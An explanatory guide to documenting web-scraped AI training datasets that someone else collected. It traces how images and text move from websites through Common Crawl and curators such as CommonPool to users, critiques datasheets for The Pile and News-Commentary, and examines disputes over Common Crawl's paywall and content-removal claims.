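# Documenting web-scraped datasets that someone else collected

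## How a web-scraped dataset reaches people who did not build it

A web-scraped dataset is a collection of text, images or video gathered automatically from public websites, usually to train AI models. The first step is crawling, in which a program fetches a page, saves what it finds and follows the links to other pages. Most developers download a dataset that other people have already crawled, filtered and published.

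A single project can reuse a large amount of data that others collected. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, assembled its most recent large mixture from 152 open datasets. The datasets totaled 25.25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which came from a handful of labs.

Much web-scraped data comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It publishes a free archive of web pages about once a month, and the November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages. The biggest AI companies seem to have moved on to their own crawlers, but open models such as Nemotron and Marin still rely on Common Crawl, according to Hall's *There is no posttraining data commons* (2026). Hardly anyone trains on the unfiltered archive. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price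 of a Sandwich* (2024) explains that Common Crawl deliberately leaves its pages uncurated, so model builders choose among filtered versions. Someone else has therefore usually decided what to filter out before a developer sees the data.

### One photograph, from website to model

For example, a photographer might take a portrait of a client, Maria, and put it on a portfolio page. The photographer adds the alt-text "Maria at the harbour", a description that screen-reading software speaks aloud to blind visitors. The portrait is a separate file, often on a different server, and the page contains its address, not the image itself.

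Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visits the page and saves it, but almost never saves the portrait. John (2023), in *Get the links to all files of a certain type for all domains*, asked the Common Crawl mailing list whether the archive includes image files. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, answered that the crawler "tries hard to avoid fetching any images". HTML pages make up around 98% of what it fetches. The archive keeps the link to the portrait, with its alt-text.

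In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) used links of this kind to build CommonPool for a competition in which every entrant trains the same kind of image-text model on a different selection of data. They extracted every image address that came with alt-text from Common Crawl's metadata files from 2014 through November 2022. After they removed duplicates, about 88 billion pairs of address and text remained. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion, or 42%.

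Those downloads ran from December 2022 to March 2023. If CCBot saved the photographer's page in 2016, the attempt to download the portrait came about seven years later. By then the photographer might have deleted the portrait, and the download would have failed, or put a different picture at the same address, and that picture would have entered the pool with the old caption.

Next, the curators used software to score each caption and image for obscene, sexual or threatening content. They discarded about 19% of the pairs, which left 13.6 billion. They then removed images that nearly matched pictures in the tests they planned to use to grade models. That left 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. They reviewed small samples by hand to set the filters, but it is very unlikely that anyone looked at Maria's portrait.

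CommonPool's curators published it as a URL table, a dataset of web addresses and text without the images themselves, so each user must download the images again. Each row holds an image's address and caption, its original width and height, scores for how well the picture and caption match, the position of any face the software detected, and a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file produces a different one. The curators included it so that users could notice if somebody had swapped an image for a harmful one.

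The row doesn't include the address of the page where the image appeared, the date of the crawl or a licence. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, stress the missing page address, because the server that delivers an image often reveals little about the image's owner. Pinterest, for instance, serves its pictures from pinimg.com. A row for Maria's portrait would link to a file on a delivery server, but not to the page that gives the photographer's name and terms.

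CommonPool's table of image addresses is on Hugging Face, a platform for downloading datasets and models. A developer who wants the images runs a script that visits the addresses one by one. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that anyone who wants to use CommonPool must therefore scrape the web. The script blurs detected faces by default, but the user can turn this off. The paper also reports 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets.

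Developers who download CommonPool in different years will train on different images, even though the dataset's name is the same. When Lee and colleagues fetched its smallest version, they could still download 9.8 million of the 12.8 million images, about 77%. The share was the same for the next size up.

### What each party can know first-hand

Hong and colleagues distinguish eleven roles in this process. Seven of them matter most for documentation, and one person or company can hold several at once.

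| Role | In the example | What they can know first-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Person shown | Maria | Whether she agreed to the portrait and to its appearance online |
| Rights owner | The photographer | Who took the picture, when, and on what terms others may copy it |
| Site host | The company that runs the portfolio site | Its terms of service and crawler rules on a given date; which account uploaded the file |
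| Collector | Common Crawl | Which pages it fetched, when, and which crawler rules it found there |
| Curator | Gadre and colleagues | Which archives they parsed, which filters they ran, which files they received |
| Distributor | Hugging Face | Which account uploaded the table, when it changed, how often people downloaded it |
| User | The developer who trains a model | Which addresses still worked, on what day, and which files came back |

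The roles at the top of the table can be hard to tell apart. A photographer may sell the rights, and a studio's marketing department may upload the picture without telling the photographer or Maria. For this reason, Hong and colleagues distinguish the uploader from the person shown.

The word "collector" is also ambiguous for images. Common Crawl collected the page, the curators collected the portrait, and each user then collected the portrait again. The question "did the crawler follow the site's rules?" therefore has a separate answer for each of the three visits. The rules may have changed between visits, and they may differ between the page's server and the image's. Users know firsthand only whether their own download followed the rules.

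### Text, and datasets made from other datasets

The route is shorter for text. The words are in the page itself, so Common Crawl's archive already contains them, and a curator can copy them straight into a dataset. Google's C4, the Technology Innovation Institute's RefinedWeb and Hugging Face's FineWeb all began this way. Someone who downloads one of them gets the copied text without contacting the original sites.

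One row in *dclm 14b arch*, a text dataset on Hugging Face, contains an opinion article about welfare reform by Gary MacDougal. The row also gives the name of the parent dataset and a web address at macdougal.com. The article's text still includes the line "Copyright The New York Times Company", so a user who judged ownership by the address alone would miss the newspaper's copyright claim.

Removing material from the web affects the two forms of release differently. If the photographer takes the portrait down, people who use the URL table afterwards can't get it from that address, although earlier downloaders still have their copies. If a site takes an article down, a text dataset that already includes it doesn't change. Some bulky material is still released as lists of addresses. For *LAION Big Video Dataset*, a 2026 project, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues gathered 1.3 billion video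 addresses from Common Crawl and downloaded 80 million of the videos.

Datasets are also built from other datasets. Gadre and colleagues ran their best filter over CommonPool and released DataComp-1B, the 1.4 billion pairs that passed. Hugging Face hosts UCSC-VLAA's *Recap-DataComp-1B*, whose name indicates that it is a reworked version of DataComp-1B, and a second Hugging Face account offers a duplicate of it. The duplicate is five steps from the original websites: Common Crawl, CommonPool, DataComp-1B, the reworked version and the copy. At any step, someone may have dropped a column or rewritten a description.

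Mixtures are harder still to document, because the same page can come from several source datasets. When Marin's team compared its 18.71 billion documents with one another, it removed 2.33 billion as duplicates, about one in eight. If two source datasets contain the same page, the copy that is kept comes with documentation from only one of them.

### Datasheets, licences and other terms

The fullest form of documentation is the datasheet, which answers a standard set of questions about how a dataset was made, what it contains and what its limits are. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. Their questions range from why the dataset was made to who will maintain it, and CommonPool's datasheet numbers them up to 59. *Data Governance for Generative and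 Agentic AI* (2026) says that no training dataset should enter a registry without a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues did not, however, intend a datasheet to verify or prove a dataset's composition.

A dataset card is the shorter description on a dataset's page at a distributor. The card for the largest version of CommonPool, ML Foundations' *DataComp XLarge Pool*, is a couple of short paragraphs long. According to the card, the table of addresses and captions is licensed under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source. The card also states that the images "are under their own copyrights" and that anyone who uses the table does so at their own risk.

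To understand that card, a reader has to distinguish copyright, copyright notices and licences. Lee and colleagues explain that, in the United States, copyright automatically protects an original work once its maker has fixed it in a tangible form. A copyright notice, such as "©" with a name and a year, is a public claim to that protection. A licence gives permission to do specified things with the work. So CC-BY-4.0 can cover the row that describes Maria's portrait even if the photographer has not licensed the portrait to anyone.

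Website operators can also use a robots.txt file to list what automated crawlers may fetch. To keep Common Crawl out of a whole site, an operator adds two lines, "User-agent: CCBot" and "Disallow: /", according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The instruction applies only to later visits, so adding those lines in 2024 did not affect the copies of a site's pages in a 2016 archive or the datasets that curators had already made from them.

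Personal data is information about a person whom somebody could identify from it, either directly or by combining it with other information. Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation impose duties on those who handle it. The term covers more than names and faces. If Maria's face is blurred, the caption still gives her first name and a place, and the image address might include the photographer's business name, which could be enough for someone who knows the town to identify her. CommonPool's curators acknowledge in their datasheet that individuals may remain identifiable after blurring, and Hong and colleagues later found passport numbers and CVs in the pool.

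### Questions about events the user did not witness

Gebru and colleagues wrote their questions for the people who create a dataset, and advised them to read the whole list before collecting anything. They assumed that whoever answered had been there for the collection. They asked how the creators acquired the data and over what period, whether they notified the people in it, whether those people consented and can withdraw, and whether anyone conducted an ethical review.

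A developer who trains on CommonPool today faces much the same questions from customers, journal reviewers, regulators or the people in the pictures. But the developer took part only in the latest download. Maria's conversation with her photographer, CCBot's visit and the curators' download all happened before the developer had heard of the dataset.

Upstream papers, where they exist, may fill some of the gap in documentation. In the mailing-list thread *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?* (2022), Tom Morris replied "I've never seen such a thing" and referred the questioner to the organisation's terms and conditions. Gebru and colleagues also anticipated the difficulty, writing that many datasets come from sources such as scraped websites, with no way of asking the people in them for consent.

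An honest record can still be useful if the user who writes it labels each item as checked, relayed or unknown. A checked claim is one about the data that the user has tested. A relayed claim is one the user repeats from upstream without testing, and it should name whoever made it. Everything else is unknown, and the record should list it as such, because a reader cannot tell whether a blank means "no", "nobody asked" or "nobody can find out".

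If the user requested the portrait's address on 3 November 2026, received a file and found that its hash matched the table, the user can report this as a checked claim. The statement that the curators downloaded the image between December 2022 and March 2023 is a relayed claim from Gadre and colleagues' datasheet. Whether Maria agreed to have her picture online is unknown.

The grades describe how the user knows something, not whether it is true, so a relayed claim may be accurate. A checked claim needs a date because it can become outdated, as when an address that worked in November fails in December. A figure on an official-looking page is still a relayed claim until somebody tests it. For example, the Hugging Face page for ML Foundations' *datacomp_xlarge* lists 12.8 billion rows, and a user who has read that number but not counted the rows has only a relayed claim.

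A single sentence about a dataset often mixes facts the user can check, claims relayed from the curators, and things the user doesn't know. An example is "We trained on CommonPool, 12.8 billion public images from 2023." The user can count the rows and the images that actually downloaded, which will almost certainly be fewer. The year is a relayed claim about when the curators downloaded the images, and the user's own download has a different date. "Public" might mean only that the images could be downloaded without a password, which the user can test. If it means that the people who made the images or appear in them chose to publish them, the user doesn't know whether it is true.

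## What users write about data they did not collect

The Pile is a collection of 211 million documents from 22 sources, which the research group EleutherAI released in January 2021 for training language models. EleutherAI scraped some of the sources itself and downloaded the others from whoever had already collected them. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) answers the standard datasheet questions for the whole collection. The Pile is now outdated as a training set, but its datasheet is still a useful example of how curators describe data that other people collected.

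*Datasheet for the Pile* gives more detail about the origins of some data than others. EleutherAI fetched the Hacker News comments from the site itself, so the datasheet could describe their collection first-hand. It lists the collection methods for the court opinions and film subtitles as unknown. It says little about how Books3, a set of 196,640 books, was made, because not all of the methods are public, and it refers readers to the set's maker, Shawn Presser. It also states that, for any dataset EleutherAI did not collect, it is not known how the data collectors were paid. People who gathered new data for The Pile were invited to be authors on its paper.

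"Do not know" is a useful answer because the next user then knows not to look for the information here. Some other answers are harder to use. Asked whether the people in the data had been notified, Biderman and colleagues answered "No". They can vouch that EleutherAI gave no notice, but a website could have notified its users without the curators knowing. On consent, they wrote that the extent varies by dataset and referred readers to the paper on The Pile.

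The weakest answer in the Pile's documentation is "Not applicable", given to the question of whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. The Pile contains 517,401 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and debates from the European Parliament in which the curators kept the speakers' names. "Not applicable" would suit one of the 22 sources, a set of mathematics problems that a DeepMind program generated, but for the whole collection the answer is yes. The next question is about sensitive data, such as health or religion, and the curators answer that they expect the Pile contains some but don't know how much.

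A reader can catch other mistakes without opening the data. Biderman and colleagues wrote in their datasheet that EleutherAI had collected everything before 1 September 2020, but the Hacker News posts run to about 20 September. Two of the datasheet's answers still contain the placeholder "[date]". Anyone who copies the datasheet into their own documentation also copies these mistakes.

### Answers to a different question

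CommonPool's curators were closer to the collection, because they downloaded the images themselves. They wrote that they had not notified anyone. On ethical review, they first cited the team behind LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset they had modeled CommonPool on. That team had decided it didn't need a review board, since it did not intervene with the people in the pictures and the data was public. The curators then added that nobody had formally reviewed CommonPool. Only this last statement answers the question, because the rest relays another team's opinion about a different dataset.

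The curators first answer the question about consent by saying that they respect robots.txt. But a site's operator writes that file, and the question was about the people in the data, who can't use it to refuse. The curators also concede that someone may have uploaded a picture without the consent of the person in it.

In *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues wanted users of machine translation data to document it when its creators had not. They filled in two datasheets as examples, one for Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates, and one for News-Commentary, a set of political and economic articles that researchers at the University of Edinburgh had crawled from the website Project Syndicate. Each datasheet opens with a warning that the dataset's creator did not fill it in.

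People documenting a dataset they did not collect can easily report that something never happened when they only failed to find evidence of it. For Europarl, Costa-jussà and colleagues wrote that there had "apparently" been no ethical review. For News-Commentary they dropped the "apparently", although they had not taken part in that collection either.

### Why a page that opens is not proof of lawful collection

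One question in the same News-Commentary datasheet is whether there are guarantees that the collection broke no law and violated nobody's rights. Costa-jussà and colleagues answered that anyone could access the data on the website at any time, which "implies that the acquisition is legal".

Being able to open a page without a password doesn't establish a right to copy thousands of such pages, keep them and publish the result. That depends on who owns the text, what the owner has permitted, which country's law applies, and whether the pages contain personal data. Copyright doesn't depend on a paywall. A crawler could reach the welfare article from macdougal.com, for example, but the article still included the New York Times Company's copyright line.

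The argument is also too broad. An ordinary crawler collects only pages it can reach, so if access made collection lawful, every ordinary crawl would be lawful and there would be no reason to ask whether a particular one was.

Costa-jussà and colleagues last reviewed their datasheet on 25 May 2020, but the first version of News-Commentary came out in 2007. That a page was accessible in 2020 is poor evidence of what the site's terms allowed when the Edinburgh researchers crawled it. The person who put a page online may also have had no right to do so. CommonPool's curators warn that public pages can contain private data that someone posted out of malice or ignorance.

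Costa-jussà and colleagues attached the condition that nobody had used the data in breach of the website's terms. But they didn't report those terms, so the condition doesn't settle whether the collection was lawful. It may well have been, but they had no evidence either way, and "unknown" would have been the right answer. Their case for Europarl is better because the Parliament itself published the debates, though there too they say only that one should be able to assume that it complied with the law.

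Biderman and colleagues made a narrower claim from a similar fact. They wrote that The Pile does not expose any confidential data that was previously inaccessible, because all of its data was already public. This reasoning is sounder because the claim is about access.

### A dataset from 2026

GDELT, a database that extracts themes, people and places from the world's news, stopped collecting for more than two weeks in June 2025. For *ReGKG-2025*, Klimin (2026) rebuilt a sample of the missing records from articles in Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. The sample has 281,620 records from 4,301 news sources. Klimin left the full articles out of the release and wrote that access to an archive does not establish permission to redistribute the reporting.

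The documentation of each record's source is far better than The Pile's. Every row gives the article's address, the archive that held it and the time of capture. Rows for the 25,003 articles from Common Crawl also give the name of the archive file and the exact position within it, so a user can fetch the same bytes and compare. Klimin flagged the 8,062 records in which the archive's copy is older than the article's stated publication time, which should be impossible.

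The release's twelve files don't include a datasheet, and the paper doesn't cover notice, consent or ethical review. Consent matters here because, as Klimin acknowledges, the records keep personal names and can include quoted passages. Klimin also notes that both may contain errors because software extracted them.

The table compares the four datasets. "First-hand" marks statements about what the writers themselves did or failed to do. The writers don't need to test these statements, but each becomes a relayed claim when a later user repeats it.

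| Question | The Pile | CommonPool | News-Commentary | ReGKG-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collected the data? | EleutherAI for some sources (first-hand), named third parties for others (relayed); method unknown for court opinions and subtitles | The curators fetched the images (first-hand) from addresses in Common Crawl (relayed) | Researchers in Edinburgh (relayed) | Two web archives (relayed, but a user can check each copy) |
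| Were people notified? | No (first-hand, for EleutherAI only) | No (first-hand, for the curators only) | No direct answer | No answer |
| Did they consent? | "Varies by dataset", with details in another paper (relayed) | Crawler rules respected; the people's consent is unknown | Left to the newspaper's policies (unknown) | No answer |
| Was there ethical review? | No formal review, as EleutherAI has no review board (first-hand) | No formal review (first-hand) | "No" (really unknown) | No answer |
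| Can anyone identify individuals? | "Not applicable" (wrong) | Possibly, even after face blurring; the curators tested the face detector (checked) | Possibly, depending on the article (untested) | Yes, names remain (first-hand) |

In the last four rows, only the answer about face blurring is based on a test. CommonPool's curators evaluated the fairness of models trained on the data, and Klimin compared extracted names and themes with GDELT's own records for a week that GDELT had covered. But neither test could show whether the people in the data knew about the collection or agreed to it.

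### How common the gaps are

Four datasets are too few to show what is typical, but two groups of researchers have each reviewed the documentation for about a hundred datasets. Both found that few documents mention consent.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) lists 143 indicators of ethical and trustworthy practice, each a question about a dataset's documentation, such as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" The answers record only whether the researchers found the practice mentioned. The researchers, at Sony AI, applied the indicators to 114 datasets that include human voices, such as speech recordings and videos of people talking. They took 77 datasets with more than ten citations from the website Papers with Code and added others from related papers and their own knowledge of the field.

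They grouped the 143 indicators into categories instead of scoring each one, and gave a dataset credit for a whole category if the dataset's documents met any one indicator in it. Consent has nine indicators, including whether it was informed and whether people could withdraw it later, so a dataset could get credit for consent with one sentence on any of them.

Even under a generous scoring rule, documents for scraped datasets, and for datasets derived from existing ones, hardly ever mentioned consent or privacy. Datasets collected directly from people or through crowdsourcing did better on most of the ethical categories. Ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half of all the datasets met, and naming any licence was enough to meet it, even if it was the wrong one. Scraped and derived data made up 55% of the main material in the datasets. Speech collections of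 more than 1,000 hours were usually scraped, although volunteers have given Common Voice more than 30,000 hours of recordings.

The difference between collection methods is partly expected. A team that records people in a studio has to speak to them and can write down what it told them, whereas a team that scrapes YouTube never meets the people in the videos. The scores don't show that scrapers are more careless about paperwork, since some of them may have had nothing to report. Hutiri and colleagues studied only datasets with voices, so the rates may differ for web text.

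Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined the download pages of 25 popular datasets from each of four repositories (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine repository). They recorded whether each page had the items on a list that they based mainly on datasheets, and they didn't count information that the creators had given only in a paper. The study first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023, so its findings are older than its date suggests.

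| Information on the download page | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Number of examples | 90% |
| Licence and terms of use | 79% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Who collected the data and how they were paid | 8% |
| Consent (datasets about people only) | 5% |

The sample included 38 datasets about people, so 5% is two datasets. Only one of the 100 pages sampled had anything on ethical review, and none had an analysis of how the data might affect the people in it. Readers could usually learn what the data was good for, but rarely how it was created.

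The sample of 100 datasets includes some that weren't scraped, and popular datasets tend to be old. Only 30 of the 100 had changed since the start of 2021. Rondina and colleagues argue that age doesn't excuse the gaps in documentation, since the maintainers could have updated the pages.

Both groups measured whether information was present but not whether it was true, so a page with a confident, wrong answer would have scored better than one with a blank. Rondina and colleagues describe completeness as only the first thing to check.

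### What fourteen practitioners said they would do

These gaps matter when someone has to decide whether to use the data. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025 about data quality and the law. Most were data scientists or engineers in fields such as banking, retail, health and transport, and four did legal and compliance work in auditing.

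The interviewers asked interviewees what their team would realistically do in a test case. The team receives a dataset from a third party that could make its model more accurate, but the documentation is incomplete. It is unclear how, why or under what conditions the data was collected, and management wants to use it quickly.

Several said they would resist the pressure and block the dataset until someone clarified the legal basis and how the data was collected. One freelance data engineer said data from a source they could not trust "becomes a time bomb". Others admitted that they sometimes give in to the deadline. A machine learning engineer who builds sales forecasts at a large retailer said they might run experiments with the dataset "just to see if it helps", though they knew this fell short of the GDPR's standards.

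Wang and Groth give no count for either group, and with 14 people a count would mean little. They recruited through professional contacts and industry events, and the sample leans towards men and large companies. They also relied on what people said they would do and did not observe them doing it. People talking to researchers about legal compliance have a reason to sound careful, so the promises to block the dataset deserve more doubt than the engineer's admission. The interviews are good evidence that some practitioners would experiment with data of unknown origin and know that they shouldn't, but they don't show how many.

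The test case also wasn't specifically about web scraping, since a third-party dataset might be a bank's customer records. But a developer who downloads scraped data will often be in the same position, with even less chance of finding the person who knows the answer.

### Why the answers are missing

Tracing data that someone else collected takes time. A data scientist at a bank told Wang and Groth that to retrace a dataset from its source to the finished model, they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools", even though all the teams work for the same employer. A user of scraped data would have to contact the curator, Common Crawl and the owners of millions of websites, none of whom has to reply.

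There is little reward for documenting data that someone else collected. The practitioners described this work as invisible and said that performance reviews and project plans rarely allow for it. One engineer's team diagrammed where its data had come from only when something went wrong. It is also often unclear whose job the documentation is. At one company, the data team thought the lawyers were reviewing the procedures, and the lawyers thought the data team was in control.

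The form that people fill in also affects what they write. Rondina and colleagues found a licence on every OpenML and UC Irvine page they checked, but on only 48% of the Hugging Face pages. They attribute differences like this to whether the repository has a field for the information. But a field works best for things that the person filling it in knows or can look up, such as a licence name. Klimin's script recorded the capture time of 281,620 articles, but a script can't find out whether the people named in them agreed to the articles being collected.

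Part of the problem is that Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet's questions for people who make datasets. Costa-jussà and colleagues therefore adapted the form for users. They removed the separate questions about how the creators acquired the data, who collected it, how much those people earned and how long it took, because a user would rarely know the answers, and added an open question asking for any verified details.

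Their version is easier to finish, but they also added a question about whether the collection had broken any law, which a user can't answer without knowing how the data was collected. The person filling in the form therefore has to judge whether the collection was legal after skipping most of the evidence. For News-Commentary, that judgment was based on the one thing an outsider could see, that the website opened.

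## Judging the collector, with Common Crawl as the example

Users who document a web-scraped dataset get much of their information from its collector, so they need a reason to believe what the collector reports.

### When relying on someone else is reasonable

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it if they have good reason to think someone else has it. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Many would not have known how the others arrived at the result.

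Hardwig's argument works only if the other person has the evidence. Common Crawl has evidence of what its own crawler did, but not of whether Maria agreed to have her portrait online, so citing Common Crawl on that question adds no support.

Hardwig also considered how outsiders can object to an expert whose evidence they can't assess. They can ask whether the expert has a stake in the outcome, or won't admit a mistake for fear of losing standing. Such questions about the speaker are irrelevant in most arguments, but they matter here because the outsider has little else to judge by.

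A user can rely on a claim Common Crawl makes without trusting Common Crawl in general. Trust means accepting its statements because Common Crawl made them, whereas a user can accept a single statement for reasons that bear on that statement. The same user can therefore rely on the date Common Crawl gives for a page and doubt what it says about deleting pages. But if an organisation has misled people about one thing, its other statements deserve more doubt, especially those that nobody else can check.

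Scientists who reuse other people's data consider more than the collector's honesty. Faniel and Jacobsen, in *Reusing Scientific Data* (2010), interviewed earthquake engineers and found that they considered whether a colleague's data was relevant, understandable and trustworthy. Zimmerman, in *New Knowledge from Old Data* (2008), found that ecologists used their own fieldwork experience to recover local details that had been lost by the time the data became public. AI developers often lack equivalent experience with web crawling. Someone who has written a crawler would think to ask whether Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, runs the scripts on a web page, and the main dispute about Common Crawl and paywalls depends on the answer.

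These studies and Hardwig's argument suggest five questions to ask about a collector:

- Did it collect the data for a purpose close to the user's own?
- Does it publish its method?
- Can outsiders check what it says?
- Does it correct its mistakes?
- What does it gain if people believe it?

A bad answer to one question doesn't rule out using the data, but it shows which of the collector's claims need support from another source.

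### What Common Crawl is for

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl after leaving Google, which he feared could become a "monopoly of innovation" because of all the data it held. He wanted small companies and individuals to have the kind of crawl that only large search companies could afford. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, gives the fullest account of how the organisation works. Baack interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in mid-2023, for about 40 minutes each, and read its website and mailing list.

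For most of Common Crawl's history, its users were mainly researchers, and its policy of light curation suits them. The director told Baack that someone measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs the hate speech left in. The main exception to light curation is spam. Networks of junk sites can trap a crawler, so staff watch for them and intervene by hand.

Common Crawl chooses pages mostly by how well connected their websites are. Each domain gets a score called harmonic centrality. In the standard formula, every other domain adds one divided by the number of links needed to reach the domain being scored. A domain with three others linking to it directly and four more two links away would score 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. Higher-scoring domains are more likely to be in a crawl and to have more of their pages fetched. Common Crawl then raises the priority of addresses that are new or that it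 hasn't visited for a while. Even so, about half the addresses in each monthly crawl had been in an earlier one.

This method favours prominent sites over obscure ones. It also favours English, partly because the crawler runs from the United States and multilingual sites tend to send it their English version. Baack reported that most of the content was English, while Common Crawl (2024), in a submission to a UK government consultation on copyright and AI, put the share at about 43%. Anyone who needs the figure for a particular dataset should measure it.

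The engineer said it was "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the whole web. Staff thought the crawl was "reasonably representative" but couldn't tell Baack in what way, since nobody knows how big the web is.

So Common Crawl's purpose suits someone who wants a large, varied sample of well-linked web pages, but not someone who needs data that is free of harmful material or cleared for training. In the UK submission, Common Crawl argued that its right to crawl and archive public pages must be protected and that responsibility for following the law lies where the data is "ultimately used". A developer who writes that the data is suitable for training because it came from Common Crawl is relying on a judgment that Common Crawl expressly leaves to the developer.

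### Whether outsiders can check its method

In the same submission, Common Crawl said that CCBot "strictly honors" robots.txt, identifies itself, never logs in to private sites and doesn't bypass paywalls. Rich Skrenta, its executive director, repeated most of this in November 2025 and added that Common Crawl publishes its crawling code. These statements describe how the crawler behaves, which Common Crawl is in a position to know.

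Outsiders can also check some of them. With each crawl, Common Crawl publishes both the pages and the robots.txt files it fetched. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists these files alongside the 2.10 billion pages collected between 2 and 18 June. In principle, anyone can therefore compare a site's rules with the pages that CCBot took from it. This is a strong reason to take the robots.txt claim seriously, because a collector that ignored the rules would be publishing evidence that it had done so.

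The claim still has gaps. Common Crawl says on its website that it checks "periodically" whether a site's robots.txt has changed. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for American publishers, asked in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) what "periodically" meant. If the checks were a week apart, CCBot could obey its saved copy of robots.txt and still fetch pages that the site had blocked it from days earlier.

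A Dutch case raises a different doubt, about whether Common Crawl has always respected robots.txt. The anti-piracy foundation BREIN sent Common Crawl a formal notice about Dutch newspaper articles. According to BREIN's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Common Crawl then said it would "henceforth" respect robots.txt. The word implies that it had not always done so, whereas Skrenta maintains that Common Crawl's principles haven't changed in over a decade. BREIN was summarising its opponent's statement, so one word in its report is weak evidence. The saved robots.txt rules and pages for the Dutch newspapers would be much better evidence.

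### Articles behind paywalls

Common Crawl's promise about paywalls is harder to interpret. A newspaper's server can check whether a visitor subscribes and send non-subscribers only the opening paragraphs. Or it can send everyone the whole article, with a script that runs in the browser and hides the text from anyone who hasn't paid.

Alex Reisner reported in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (The Atlantic, November 2025) that CCBot never runs the script, so it saves the complete article. He found millions of articles in the archive from publications that normally charge readers, including The Economist, The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic itself. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the findings in detail.

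Common Crawl replied the same day. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) wrote that CCBot collects publicly accessible pages, doesn't log in and uses no method "designed to evade access restrictions", but didn't mention scripts. These claims are compatible with Reisner's account, because a crawler that saves what the server sends has not logged in, and it may skip scripts simply because that takes less computing.

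But Skrenta ended with a broader claim: "We do not scrape paywalled material." Most readers would take "paywalled material" to mean articles people have to pay to read. In that sense, the claim is false if Reisner's account is right, and the reply does not contradict that account.

Common Crawl had offered another explanation in its UK submission. Publishers sometimes put an article online for free and move it behind a paywall later, so the archived copy may date from the free period. That could account for some of the articles Reisner found, but not those that already had a paywall script when CCBot crawled them.

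A user can't easily tell these cases apart. The archive keeps each page's code, where a paywall script might still be visible. Curators of text datasets usually extract the words and discard the code, so their users see only a complete article. A developer who downloads such a dataset therefore shouldn't write that it contains no paywalled articles, even though Common Crawl's promise might seem to support that claim.

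### What "removed" means

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove articles it had already collected. That November, a spokesperson for the newspaper said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner later found many Times articles still in the archive. When he told the newspaper, the same spokesperson said the Times understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the content and was still working on the rest.

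The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightsholders, made a similar request in July 2024. In December, Common Crawl's attorney wrote that it had started removing the members' content "from the data archive" and that about 50% was gone. Other publishers heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

Reisner checked when the archive's files had last changed. None of the files holding web content appeared to have been modified since 2016, so it is hard to see what the percentages could have measured. Skrenta told Reisner that the file format is meant to be immutable and that "you can't delete anything from it", but did not explain where the figures came from.

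Common Crawl's search page also showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain articles from the site. Reisner found the same kind of wrong result for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had concluded from the search page that its articles were gone.

In the published reply, Skrenta denied lying to anyone but confirmed that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files without "breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls, or filters them, and blocks access to them through its public search tools. Skrenta added that those tools were not designed to confirm whether a page had been removed.

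This explanation is believable, and web archives have good reasons to keep old files unchanged. But the Danish publishers received a different explanation. Someone who reads that half of their content has been removed from an archive will think that half of the copies no longer exist, whereas under Skrenta's explanation all of them still do. Common Crawl could have given that explanation when the first publisher asked.

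"Can't" may also be too strong, since the obstacles seem to be practical difficulty and policy. An archive's owner can produce a new version of a file without a particular page, although this takes work and breaks references to the old version. The News/Media Alliance pointed out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms to remove any content at any time.

Common Crawl does publish errata for technical errors, which is good practice. In one, it warns that it has cut off files at 5 MiB since the March 2025 crawl, and at 1 MiB (about a million bytes) before that. So users have more reason to rely on what Common Crawl says about file lengths than on what it has told publishers about deletion.

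### The publishers' demands in 2026

On 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl that some of its members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". The Alliance asked Common Crawl to remove the pages promptly and state publicly that it doesn't own them and can't authorise their use. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, were opting out.

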